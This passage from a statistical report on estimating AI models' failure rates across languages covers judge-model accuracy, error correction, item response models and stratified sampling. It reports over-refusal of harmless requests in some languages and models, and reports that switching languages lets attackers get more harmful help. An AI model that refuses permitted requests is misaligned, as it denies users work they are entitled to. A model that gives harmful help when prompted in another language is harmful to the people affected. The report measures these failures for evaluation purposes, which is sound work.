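| Refused | 36.7% | 54.2% |
| Harmful, as a share of harmful and refused | 26% | 25% |

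Without the off-target responses, the two models are almost identical. Grok 4.3 apparently understood more Amharic and was about as likely as its predecessor to refuse what it understood. The increase still matters for users, because they would receive more harmful answers. However, the judge model agreed with human labels on only 57 percent of Amharic responses across the models checked, so this example is suggestive at best.

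### How reliable are judge models in each language?

Researchers often don't check judge models against trusted labels in the languages where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models outside English or in several languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, which was sometimes English. One paper built a judge for dialogues in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check of any kind, including three that judged text in low-resource languages.

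*TukaBench* had three native speakers per language label responses as harmful, refused or off-target, then compared the majority label with the labels from three judge models.

| Agreement with human labels | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
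| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

GPT-4.1, which produced the benchmark's main results, was the best of the three judges in Swahili and the worst in the other five languages. A judge that does well in one language may therefore be a poor choice for another. Agreement with the human labels also depended on which model wrote the response. Opus 5 matched them on 81.6 percent of Grok 4's Amharic responses but only 50.0 percent of Grok 3's.

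Judges can do much better when they only have to separate safe from unsafe responses. Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports lower values for GPT-4o: 0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali and 0.63 in Kannada. There, agreement varied more between kinds of request than between languages, from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

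*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually matched human labels on more than 85 percent of responses, but did clearly worse in Igbo. A language's resource level does not reliably predict this agreement, though, since the judge's ratings in the joint testing exercise differed from people's most often in Japanese, a high-resource language.

People also agree with each other less in some languages. In *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers per language labeled hallucinations, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 in English and 0.74 in Hindi. So when a judge disagrees with one human annotator, the annotator may sometimes be wrong.

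A single agreement figure can mislead in either direction. If 95 percent of responses are safe, a judge that labels everything safe has 95 percent agreement but misses every unsafe response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement overstates consistency when one label dominates.

Kappa can make a judge look unreliable even when it makes few mistakes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same correct answers in up to about 18 languages per task, so an ideal judge would have accepted every one. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 across languages and conclude that judges are unreliable. But on a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers and still had a kappa of only 0.14. When nearly all labels are the same, a few scattered mistakes can bring kappa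 close to zero.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two separate figures are more useful than agreement. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. The judge flags some real failures and some acceptable responses, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

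Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of requests in both English and language B, and the judge is worse in B. For every 10,000 responses, 500 of them failures, the judge reports:

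| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Real failures flagged | 475 | 350 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 95 | 665 |
| Observed rate | 5.7% | 10.15% |
| Corrected rate | 5% | 5% |

The judge makes language B look almost twice as bad as English, although it misses more of the real failures in B. This happens because real failures are rare, and false alarms among the 9,500 acceptable responses outnumber them. In B, the judge flags 10.15 percent of all responses, catches 70 percent of real failures and correctly passes 93 percent of acceptable responses. The corrected failure rate is therefore (0.1015 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.0315 / 0.63, or 5 percent.

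A judge's errors can also hide a real difference between languages. If the true rate in language B were 10 percent, twice the rate in English, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.99 in B, the measured rate would be 5.4 percent. B would then look slightly safer than English.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier test in which researchers translated parts of harmful requests into Spanish. Its judge caught 14 of 15 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 6 of 170 safe ones, for a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.965. Gemini 2.5 Flash's observed rates were 3.2 percent in English and 10.1 percent in Spanish. If the judge was equally accurate in both languages, the corrected rates are about zero in English and 7.3 percent in Spanish, so all of the unsafe output reported in English could be false alarms.

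Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common failures are, unlike the precision that ul Islam and colleagues used in their estimate, so a researcher can measure them on a sample with extra failures. They can still change if the failures in the sample are easier or harder to recognise than those in ordinary responses.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often. The correction is undefined when J is 0 and greatly magnifies errors when J is near 0. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

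Even at language B's J of 0.63, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If a researcher estimated the specificity as 0.95 instead of the true 0.93, the corrected rate would be 7.9 percent. With an estimate of 0.90, it would be 0.25 percent. If the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which shows how wide its margin of error should be:

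variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* responses, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. People labelled *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable responses to measure the judge. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95 percent interval around the corrected 5 percent is about 2.5 to 7.5 percent in English and 0 to about 13 percent in B. Almost all of the extra width in B comes from uncertainty about specificity and from the smaller denominator. Judging more responses with the same model would barely narrow the interval.

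Correcting B's rate with the English sensitivity and specificity would avoid the need for new labels, but it would leave most of the false gap in place. B's observed 10.15 percent would be corrected to 9.7 percent instead of 5 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same danger when researchers reuse one set of human labels to compare two models. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Reusing labels under such conditions can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler did not compare languages, but the same algebra applies to any two groups on which the judge performs differently.

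### When the reference text is thin

Tests of factual accuracy often check an answer against a reference text. Abdaljalil and colleagues, for instance, define a hallucination as a claim that the reference does not support. This works if the reference contains everything a correct answer might mention. Wikipedia articles in smaller languages are often short, and a true claim that a short article omits then counts as a hallucination:

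share unsupported = share false + share true × share of true claims missing from the reference

In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten claims about a politician in each of two languages, and nine of the ten are true in each. The English article confirms eight of the true claims, and the article in language B confirms four. The share of unsupported claims is therefore 20 percent in English and 60 percent in B, although the model made one false claim in each language.

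A reference article with little detail makes a model look worse if the test counts every unsupported claim as an error, but better if it counts only claims the article contradicts. Under the second rule, the test misses a wrong birth year if the article omits the year.

The size of this effect in published results is hard to judge. The 30-language study found no link between the size of a language's Wikipedia and its hallucination rate, but the number of articles in an edition is a weak measure of how detailed its articles are. The study's filter for article length should also have reduced the effect.

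## Can an English rate be carried over to another language?

To estimate a new model's failure rate in another language from its English rate, an analyst has to assume how the two rates are related. The simplest assumption is that they are equal. If an older model has been measured in both languages, the analyst can instead assume that the ratio or difference between its rates will hold for the new model. If no model has been measured in that language, the remaining option is to guess the ratio from the language's resource level.

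These assumptions can give very different estimates. Suppose a new model fails on 2 percent of requests in English, and an older model failed on 4 percent in English and 10 percent in language B. If the new model's rate is the same in both languages, it fails on 2 percent of requests in B. If the ratio between the two languages is the same as it was for the older model, the estimate is 5 percent, and if the difference is the same, it is 8 percent.

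### Ratios and differences in four Claude models

The figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 allow a direct test of whether English rates carry over to other languages. Anthropic sent harmful prompts on 15 topics to four of its models in seven languages. The table shows harmful-response rates, converted from the published shares of harmless responses.

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
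|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.18% | 0.34% | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.41% | 0.17% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.21% | 1.61% | 1.00% | 1.64% | 1.05% | 1.61% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.66% | 1.54% | 2.91% | 1.96% | 2.08% |

Whether English is safer than other languages depends on the model. It is the least safe language for both Opus models, but the safest for Sonnet 4.5 and joint safest for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gives no margins of error by language and calls the differences between languages minimal for the Opus models. The margin for all languages together suggests that Opus 4.6's rate for a single language is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points, so its higher English rate is probably not due to chance.

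Neither a constant ratio nor a constant difference reliably predicts a model's rate in another language from its English rate. Sonnet 4.5's Korean rate is 2.1 times its English rate, while Opus 4.6's is 0.3 times. Applying Sonnet 4.5's ratio to Opus 4.6's English rate would predict a Korean rate of 1.85 percent, and adding the difference between Sonnet 4.5's Korean and English rates would predict 2.40 percent. The measured rate was 0.28 percent. A constant difference can also predict a negative rate, which is impossible. Opus 4.6's Arabic rate is 0.76 percentage points below its English rate, and Opus 4.5's English rate is only 0.52 percent, so subtracting the same difference gives a result below zero.

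Still, every rate in the table is below 3 percent. An operator who only needed to know that the rate of harmful help was below 5 percent could have used the English rate for any of these languages and models.

Opus 4.6 refused 0.37 percent of harmless requests in English and 1.09 percent in Arabic, the language in which it gave harmful help least often. Its English rates would therefore have overstated how often it gave harmful help in Arabic and understated how often it refused harmless requests. Anthropic suggests that the model strikes a slightly different balance of caution in some languages.

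An English rate may not carry over even to other English prompts. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04 percent of the ordinary harmless prompts in English, but 8.50 percent of a harder English set, many of which had elaborate justifications or academic framing. Opus 4.6 refused 0.37 percent of the ordinary English prompts and 0.04 percent of the harder ones. For each model, the relative difference between the two English sets was larger than that between English and any other language on the ordinary prompts.

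For factual errors, the gap between English and another language sometimes has the same direction across models but not the same size. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, all six chatbots did worse in Hindi than in English, but by very different amounts. In Russian, some did better than in English and others did worse.

### Does resource level predict the ratio?

Resource level is a poor predictor of unsafe output. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B's harmful-response rate was more than 30 times as high in Japanese as in Dutch, although both are high-resource languages.

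The relationship looks stronger for the refusal rates in Aziz and colleagues' study and for Anthropic's exam scores, probably because both depend on how well a model handles a language. Skill in a language has no simple effect on how much harmful help a model gives, since a model that writes poor Amharic may fail to refuse a harmful request but also fail to answer it usefully.

Resource level is also an indirect measure of how well a model handles a language. The model's exam score in that language is more direct evidence and, unlike resource level, can differ between a small model and a large one.

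### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) relates rates between languages more carefully. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here, the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

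The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. It tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four settings for how random the output is, which gave 61 model configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

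GPT-5.2 scored the responses, and the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 and 97 percent of them. They checked only 30 responses per language and relied on machine translation for most languages.

The probability of a safe response from model *j* to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub> × [(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)])

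| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>j</sub> | The model's general robustness |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | How much more robust the model is in this language than in English |
| β<sub>i</sub> | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ<sub>L</sub> | Extra difficulty of the language, for all models and prompts |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α<sub>i</sub> | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

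The function σ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 becomes 50 percent, 2 becomes 88 percent and 5 becomes 99.3 percent. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

The equation shows why the difference between a model's English rate and its rate in another language can't be treated as constant. In this invented example, two models differ only in robustness, with θ = 3 for one and θ = 6 for the other. The prompt has β = 1 and α = 1, and the language adds a difficulty of γ = 0.5 for both models.

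| | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in language L | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust model | 11.9% | 18.2% | 1.5 | 6.3 points |
| More robust model | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 | 0.4 points |

If a language made prompts harder by the same amount for every model, the ratio of its failure rate to the English rate would be nearly constant at low failure rates, while the difference between the two rates would shrink as models improved. It would then be better to carry over the ratio than the difference.

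But the difficulty varies by model, and the equation includes δ to account for this. Across models and languages, δ had a standard deviation of 0.38, while γ, the effect shared by all models, was never larger than about 0.7. For a prompt with the average α of 2.72, a one-standard-deviation change in δ multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by about 2.8. Two models with the same English rate could easily differ by that much in another language.

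The split between γ and τ is less certain than it looks in the equation. If every prompt were equally harder in Swahili, the data alone could not show whether the cause was the language as a whole (γ) or each prompt separately (τ). To separate the two, the researchers chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts were harder in the other language and others were easier. When half of the prompts were harder and none were easier, it produced a worse selection than choosing prompts at random. A language that makes most prompts harder could therefore distort the estimates.

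### Where English was the least safe language

English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Many configurations are the same model at a different setting, so the count of separate models is more informative. At the standard setting, English had the highest failure rate for six of 16 models.

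Averaged over its configurations, Grok's unsafe-output rate was much higher in English (22.0 percent) than in Javanese (15.4 percent), Swahili (14.7 percent) or Bengali (12.3 percent). Misunderstood prompts explain little of this gap. In an audit of these four languages, a judge model labeled 2.2 percent of cases overall as failures to understand the prompt, and excluding them changed no rate by more than one percentage point.

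The Grok results also show that the ratio between two languages' rates can hold fairly well within a model family. The configurations that answer without reasoning first had rates of 35.4 percent in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali, a ratio of 0.53. The reasoning configurations failed on 10.0 percent in English, so the same ratio predicts 5.3 percent in Bengali. The actual rate was 6.8 percent. Subtracting the 16.6-point difference instead would have predicted a rate below zero.

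The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, another set of translated prompts, and found English least safe in 22 of 53 configurations. This group had eight fewer Grok configurations than in the first test, and eight GPT-family configurations where there had been none. One test therefore cannot show whether English is a model's least safe language, because the result depends partly on the prompts.

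The reversal has no established explanation. The prompts were originally written in English, so they may work better as attacks in English. The researchers consider this unlikely because the reversal appeared in only some model families and recurred on XSafety. The second reason is weaker, since XSafety's prompts were also originally written in English. The study did not include matched harmless requests, so it cannot show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or just refuses more requests of all kinds in that language.

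### Predicting a language with no data

The researchers also tested how well the equation predicts which responses are safe in a language when it is fitted without data from that language. For each of the ten languages in turn, they fitted the equation to the other nine and tested its predictions on the one left out. They scored the predictions by AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Prediction based on | AUC for an unseen language | AUC for missing responses in known languages |
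|---|---|---|
| The language's average rate | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| The model's average rate | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| The prompt's average rate in that language | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| The equation without τ | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| The full equation | 0.875 | 0.939 |

An AUC of 0.875 is high, but AUC measures only how well the predictions rank responses, so the predicted rates can still be wrong. Suppose the equation gives half the prompts a 1 percent chance of an unsafe response and the other half a 4 percent chance, when the true chances are 10 and 40 percent. The AUC is the same as it would be with the true chances because the ranking is the same, but the predicted overall rate is 2.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

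The result for an unseen language is also the same with and without τ. This makes sense because τ, γ and δ describe the language itself, and there are no data to estimate them from. The ranking has to come from the robustness of the models and the hardness of the prompts, so it is no basis for expecting a higher or lower failure rate in the new language than in any other.

The predictions can therefore help an analyst choose which prompts to test first in a new language, or which of several models most needs testing. Finding out how often a model fails in that language still requires a sample of its responses there. Even with data from every language, the equation's predicted chance of a safe response to a given prompt typically differed from the observed share by about 14 percentage points, though such errors partly cancel out over many prompts.

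Predicting results for a removed language is also easier than predicting them for a language outside the study, because the removed languages all came from the same ten and used translations of the same 315 prompts. Predictions were noticeably worse for some of them, with the AUC for single languages ranging from 0.765 to 0.910. These results don't show how well the equation would work in Amharic or Yoruba, or on requests that local users write themselves.

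For a new family of models, a simpler method worked better than the full equation. The researchers removed all the data for one family, then predicted its safety from how often the other families had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language. This gave an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.834 for the equation.

### What a pooled figure can hide

Developers often publish one combined rate for several languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers 16 policy areas and the same seven languages as the Opus 4.6 figures, but gives only pooled rates. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful requests on the API, where developers connect to the model directly, and 99.53 percent on Anthropic's own app, claude.ai.

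A pooled rate does set a limit on the rate in each tested language. The limit is highest if every failure was in that one language:

highest possible rate in a language = pooled failure rate / that language's share of the prompts

On claude.ai, the pooled failure rate was 0.47 percent. If each language had a seventh of the prompts, one of them could have failed in up to 7 × 0.47 = 3.3 percent of cases, provided the other six had no failures at all. The same calculation gives these limits for other models:

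| Model | API, pooled | API, highest in one language | claude.ai, pooled | claude.ai, highest in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 37.3% | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 25.6% | 1.46% | 10.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 23.3% | 0.80% | 5.6% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 21.4% | 0.46% | 3.2% |

Anthropic does not say how it split the prompts by language, but an equal split is a reasonable guess. In the Opus 4.6 card, the simple average of the seven language rates matches the overall rate to two decimal places for all four models, which would be unlikely if English had a much larger share. If a language made up only 5 percent of the prompts, the limit on claude.ai would rise to 9.4 percent.

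The real rates are probably far below these limits. In the Opus 4.6 card, each model's failure rate in its worst language was 1.3 to 2.5 times its pooled rate. If that held for Fable 5.1, the model would fail in its worst tested language on about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of harmful requests on claude.ai and 7 to 13 percent on the API. These estimates are rough, since ratios from one Claude model have been a poor guide to another.

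A pooled rate is much more informative when it is zero, because the rate in each language must then also be zero. Fable 5.1, for example, refused none of the harmless requests on the API in any of the seven languages.

Failure rates differ more between the API and claude.ai than between most languages. Adding the claude.ai system prompt, a set of standing instructions, cut Fable 5.1's failure rate to about an eleventh. An English rate from claude.ai is therefore a poor estimate for a developer's own product, even in English. The pooled figures don't show whether the system prompt helps as much in Hindi as it does in English.

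A pooled rate does not set an upper limit on the rate in an untested language. Haiku 4.5's harmful-response rate was at most 1.64 percent in each of the seven languages in the Opus 4.6 card. In *TukaBench*, which used different prompts, its rate in Yoruba was 58 percent on the original requests. Even if half of those harmful labels were wrong, the Yoruba rate would be more than ten times the highest rate in the seven languages.

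Published figures for newer models can be even harder to apply to a particular language. Anthropic (2026) gives no rates by language in its summary of tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent on similar requests, but the summary does not list the languages of those requests.

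Pooling affects factual tests too. Anthropic ran its main factual tests for Opus 4.6 in English and added questions from *ECLeKTic* in 12 languages, for which it reported a single combined score. It asked each question only in the language of the Wikipedia article the question was based on. The score therefore measures how well the model recalls facts in the language it probably learned them in, and doesn't measure the transfer between languages that *ECLeKTic* was built to test.

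### When English is a fair starting point

An English rate is a fair first assumption for a strong model in a language it handles about as well as English. Good signs that it does are an exam score close to its English score and very few unusable responses in a small trial. The English rate also has to come from the same model, with the same product settings and similar requests, because changing the system prompt or prompt style can change the rate more than changing the language does.

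How close the rates need to be depends on the decision. Suppose an operator can accept a model that helps with 5 percent of harmful requests, and the model's English rate is 0.5 percent. The rate in another language would have to be ten times as high to change the decision. Across the four Claude models in the Opus 4.6 card, no language's rate was more than 2.1 times the English rate, so the English figure would probably be good enough for Korean or Hindi. If the limit were 1 percent, a doubled rate would reach it, and the operator would need data from each language.

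A model's English rate is a poor guide to its rate in languages it handles badly, especially if the developer has published no results for them. It is hard to guess even whether the English rate will be too high or too low. English rates are also a poor guide for small models and for new versions of a model, since an update can make English output safer without improving other languages, as happened with Apertus-8B in Yoruba.

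An English rate can also be unusable when requests in the other language differ in content or script. An English test of general knowledge is a poor guide to how a model will answer questions about local facts, and it contains no romanised text.

For deliberate misuse, the English rate is at best a lower limit on the risk, since an attacker can switch to whichever language works.

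## How should failure rates be estimated language by language?

An operator who can't rely on an English rate has to sample the other languages. Stratified sampling, a standard survey method, suits this task. The operator divides the traffic into groups (strata), estimates a failure rate in each, and weights each rate by the group's share of the traffic.

A hypothetical assistant answers questions in English, Hindi and Yoruba. A failure is an answer with at least one false statement. In the operator's logs, 80 percent of questions are in English, 12 percent in Hindi in its usual script, 6 percent in romanised Hindi or a mix of Hindi and English, and 2 percent in Yoruba.

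### Choosing strata from traffic logs

Romanised and mixed Hindi gets its own stratum because models often handle such text differently from Hindi in its usual script. The task can matter as much as the script. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 percent of general questions and 5 percent of questions about local facts, in both English and Yoruba. If local facts make up a tenth of the English questions and half of the Yoruba ones, the overall failure rate is 1.4 percent in English and 3.0 percent in Yoruba, entirely because users ask a different mix of questions in each language.

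Splitting each language by task would reveal this, but twenty languages, two scripts and five tasks make 200 strata, and 300 prompts in each would come to 60,000 prompts. It makes sense to keep only the splits likely to change the rate.

Users also change language during a conversation. Bush and colleagues identified the dominant language of each message and counted a switch whenever it differed from that of the user's previous message. Labelling each message separately keeps a Yoruba question out of the English stratum when the conversation began in English. But answers within one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so the operator shouldn't count them as independent observations.

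### Errors in language identification

Operators usually sort messages with an automatic language identifier, and these tools do worst on the kinds of text that need separate strata. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them. GlotLID, the best overall, scored 93 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences but 72 on tweets. On sentences that mix English and Hindi, all five systems with published results named both languages less than 0.5 percent of the time.

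Language identifiers can also fail when a language is written in a different script. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, converted text in Russian, Serbian and three other languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and three of the four identifiers they tested scored zero on the converted text. Closely related languages are hard to separate too. When a sentence was valid in both Portuguese and Galician, GlotLID labelled it Portuguese 97 percent of the time and Galician 2 percent, so language counts from a traffic log could badly undercount Galician.

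When a language is rare, even a low rate of mislabelling can put a large share of other text in its stratum. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are in Yoruba, and the language identifier recognises 95 percent of them but mislabels 1 percent of all other questions as Yoruba. The Yoruba stratum then contains 190 Yoruba questions and 98 others, so about a third of it is in other languages. If the true failure rate is 6 percent in Yoruba and about 1 percent elsewhere, a sample from this stratum would give an estimate of about 4.3 percent.

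Language identifiers that do well on test sets can do much worse on real web text. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes web collections built with such identifiers in which, for many lower-resource languages, only about 5 percent of the text was in the right language.

One remedy is to merge strata that the identifier can't separate. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) merged language variants that its identifier confused and added a label for text that isn't real language. Combining several identifiers made labels more precise but missed much more text in low-resource languages, a drawback for counting traffic. Speakers can also check a few hundred messages per stratum so that the operator can correct the shares. If the test prompts come from people known to write in the language, identification errors affect only the weights.

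### The weighted rate and its margin of error

Write *w* for a stratum's share of traffic, *p* for its measured failure rate and *n* for the number of prompts tested in it. Then, summing over the strata,

overall rate = Σ *w* × *p*

variance = Σ *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The operator tests 4,000 questions sampled from the logs, and speakers of each language label the answers. (If a judge model labels them instead, the operator has to correct each stratum's rate for the judge's errors in that language before weighting it.)

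| Stratum | Share | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 25 of 2,500 | 1.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 0.800% |
| Hindi, usual script | 12% | 6 of 500 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 0.144% |
| Hindi, romanised or mixed | 6% | 10 of 500 | 2.0% | 1.1–3.6% | 0.120% |
| Yoruba | 2% | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | 4.2–8.4% | 0.120% |
| All traffic | 100% | | 1.18% | 0.84–1.53% | 1.184% |

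The square root of the variance is the standard error, here 0.175 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 0.34 points on either side of 1.18 percent. Without weights, the estimate would be higher, at 1.78 percent (71 failures in 4,000 answers), because Yoruba makes up an eighth of the test but only a fiftieth of the traffic.

The overall rate is close to the English rate, and readers cannot infer the 6 percent rate in Yoruba from it. If the Yoruba rate doubled to 12 percent, the overall rate would rise only to 1.30 percent, an increase well within the margin of error.

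Separate rates also let the operator update the overall rate when the traffic changes. If Yoruba grew to 10 percent of traffic and English fell to 72 percent, the same four rates would give an overall rate of 1.58 percent.

The intervals for the individual strata are Wilson intervals, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the model could never fail. With a true failure rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-prompt tests would give this result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated a wide range of true rates and found that the familiar 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time at 100 prompts. It recommends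 Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for tests with 15 to 100 items.

### The average, the worst language, or both?

The weighted rate measures how many failures the product causes. The invented assistant gives about 11,840 failing answers per million, of which 1,200 are in Yoruba. The stratum rate measures how often a Yoruba speaker gets a false statement. An operator responsible to both groups needs to report both rates, since a product can meet a 2 percent limit overall and far exceed it for some users.

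For harmful requests, each language's weight has to be its share of those requests, not of all traffic. If 2 percent of all messages but 10 percent of harmful ones are in Yoruba, Yoruba's weight is 10 percent.

The highest failure rate in any single language matters more than the average when an attacker can choose the language, but even the highest rate can underestimate the risk if the attacker tries several languages in turn. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a test of AI agents, one model's attack success rate was at most 69 percent in any single language, but 82 percent of the harmful tasks succeeded in at least one language.

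The highest of many measured rates also tends to be too high, because chance affects which language ranks worst. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent in each of 20 languages and the operator tests 300 prompts in each. About four times in five, at least one language would show a rate of 2 percent or more. Testing the apparent worst language again on new prompts removes this bias. The operator can also widen the intervals so that all 20 are likely to contain the true rates. Under the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for sets of comparisons, each would have to be a 99.7 percent interval.

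### How many prompts does each language need?

If a model's true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A test with no failures in 300 prompts therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/*n*. (The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more cautious, with an upper end of 1.3 percent.)

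Comparing two languages takes many more prompts. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each language needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| 1% and 6% | 210 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 42,700 |

The operator's 500 Yoruba questions are enough to show that the model fails more often in Yoruba than in English. For Hindi in its usual script, even 5,000 questions would not settle whether the small gap is real. An operator is unlikely to need to know, since the interval already shows that the Hindi rate is below 3 percent.

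Ordinary sampling is impractical in any language for severe failures that occur once in 100,000 responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose devoting more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem likely to end in a failure. Their method uses the model's internal representations to identify these responses, so outside testers could not use it on a closed model.

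These sample sizes assume independent prompts. Rewording the same request many times adds much less information than writing new requests. If each source request has *m* versions and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, then

effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The correlation between results from the same template was about 0.74. Neuwinger and colleagues used nearly 3,000 prompts per language, including about 15 versions of each request. These would provide as much information as about 260 independent prompts if the correlation were 0.74, or about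 580 if it were 0.3. Asking the same question repeatedly also adds less information than asking new questions.

### Dividing the prompts between strata

Testing in proportion to traffic leaves small languages with very few prompts. Neyman allocation, the classical alternative, gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of prompts. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this method makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. For a failure rate, that product is *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *w* is the stratum's size and *p* is its failure rate. The table compares four ways to divide the operator's 4,000 questions, with the stratum rates unchanged.

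| Allocation | English | Hindi, usual script | Hindi, romanised or mixed | Yoruba | Margin, overall rate | Interval, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3,200 | 480 | 240 | 80 | ±0.33 points | 2.5–13.5% |
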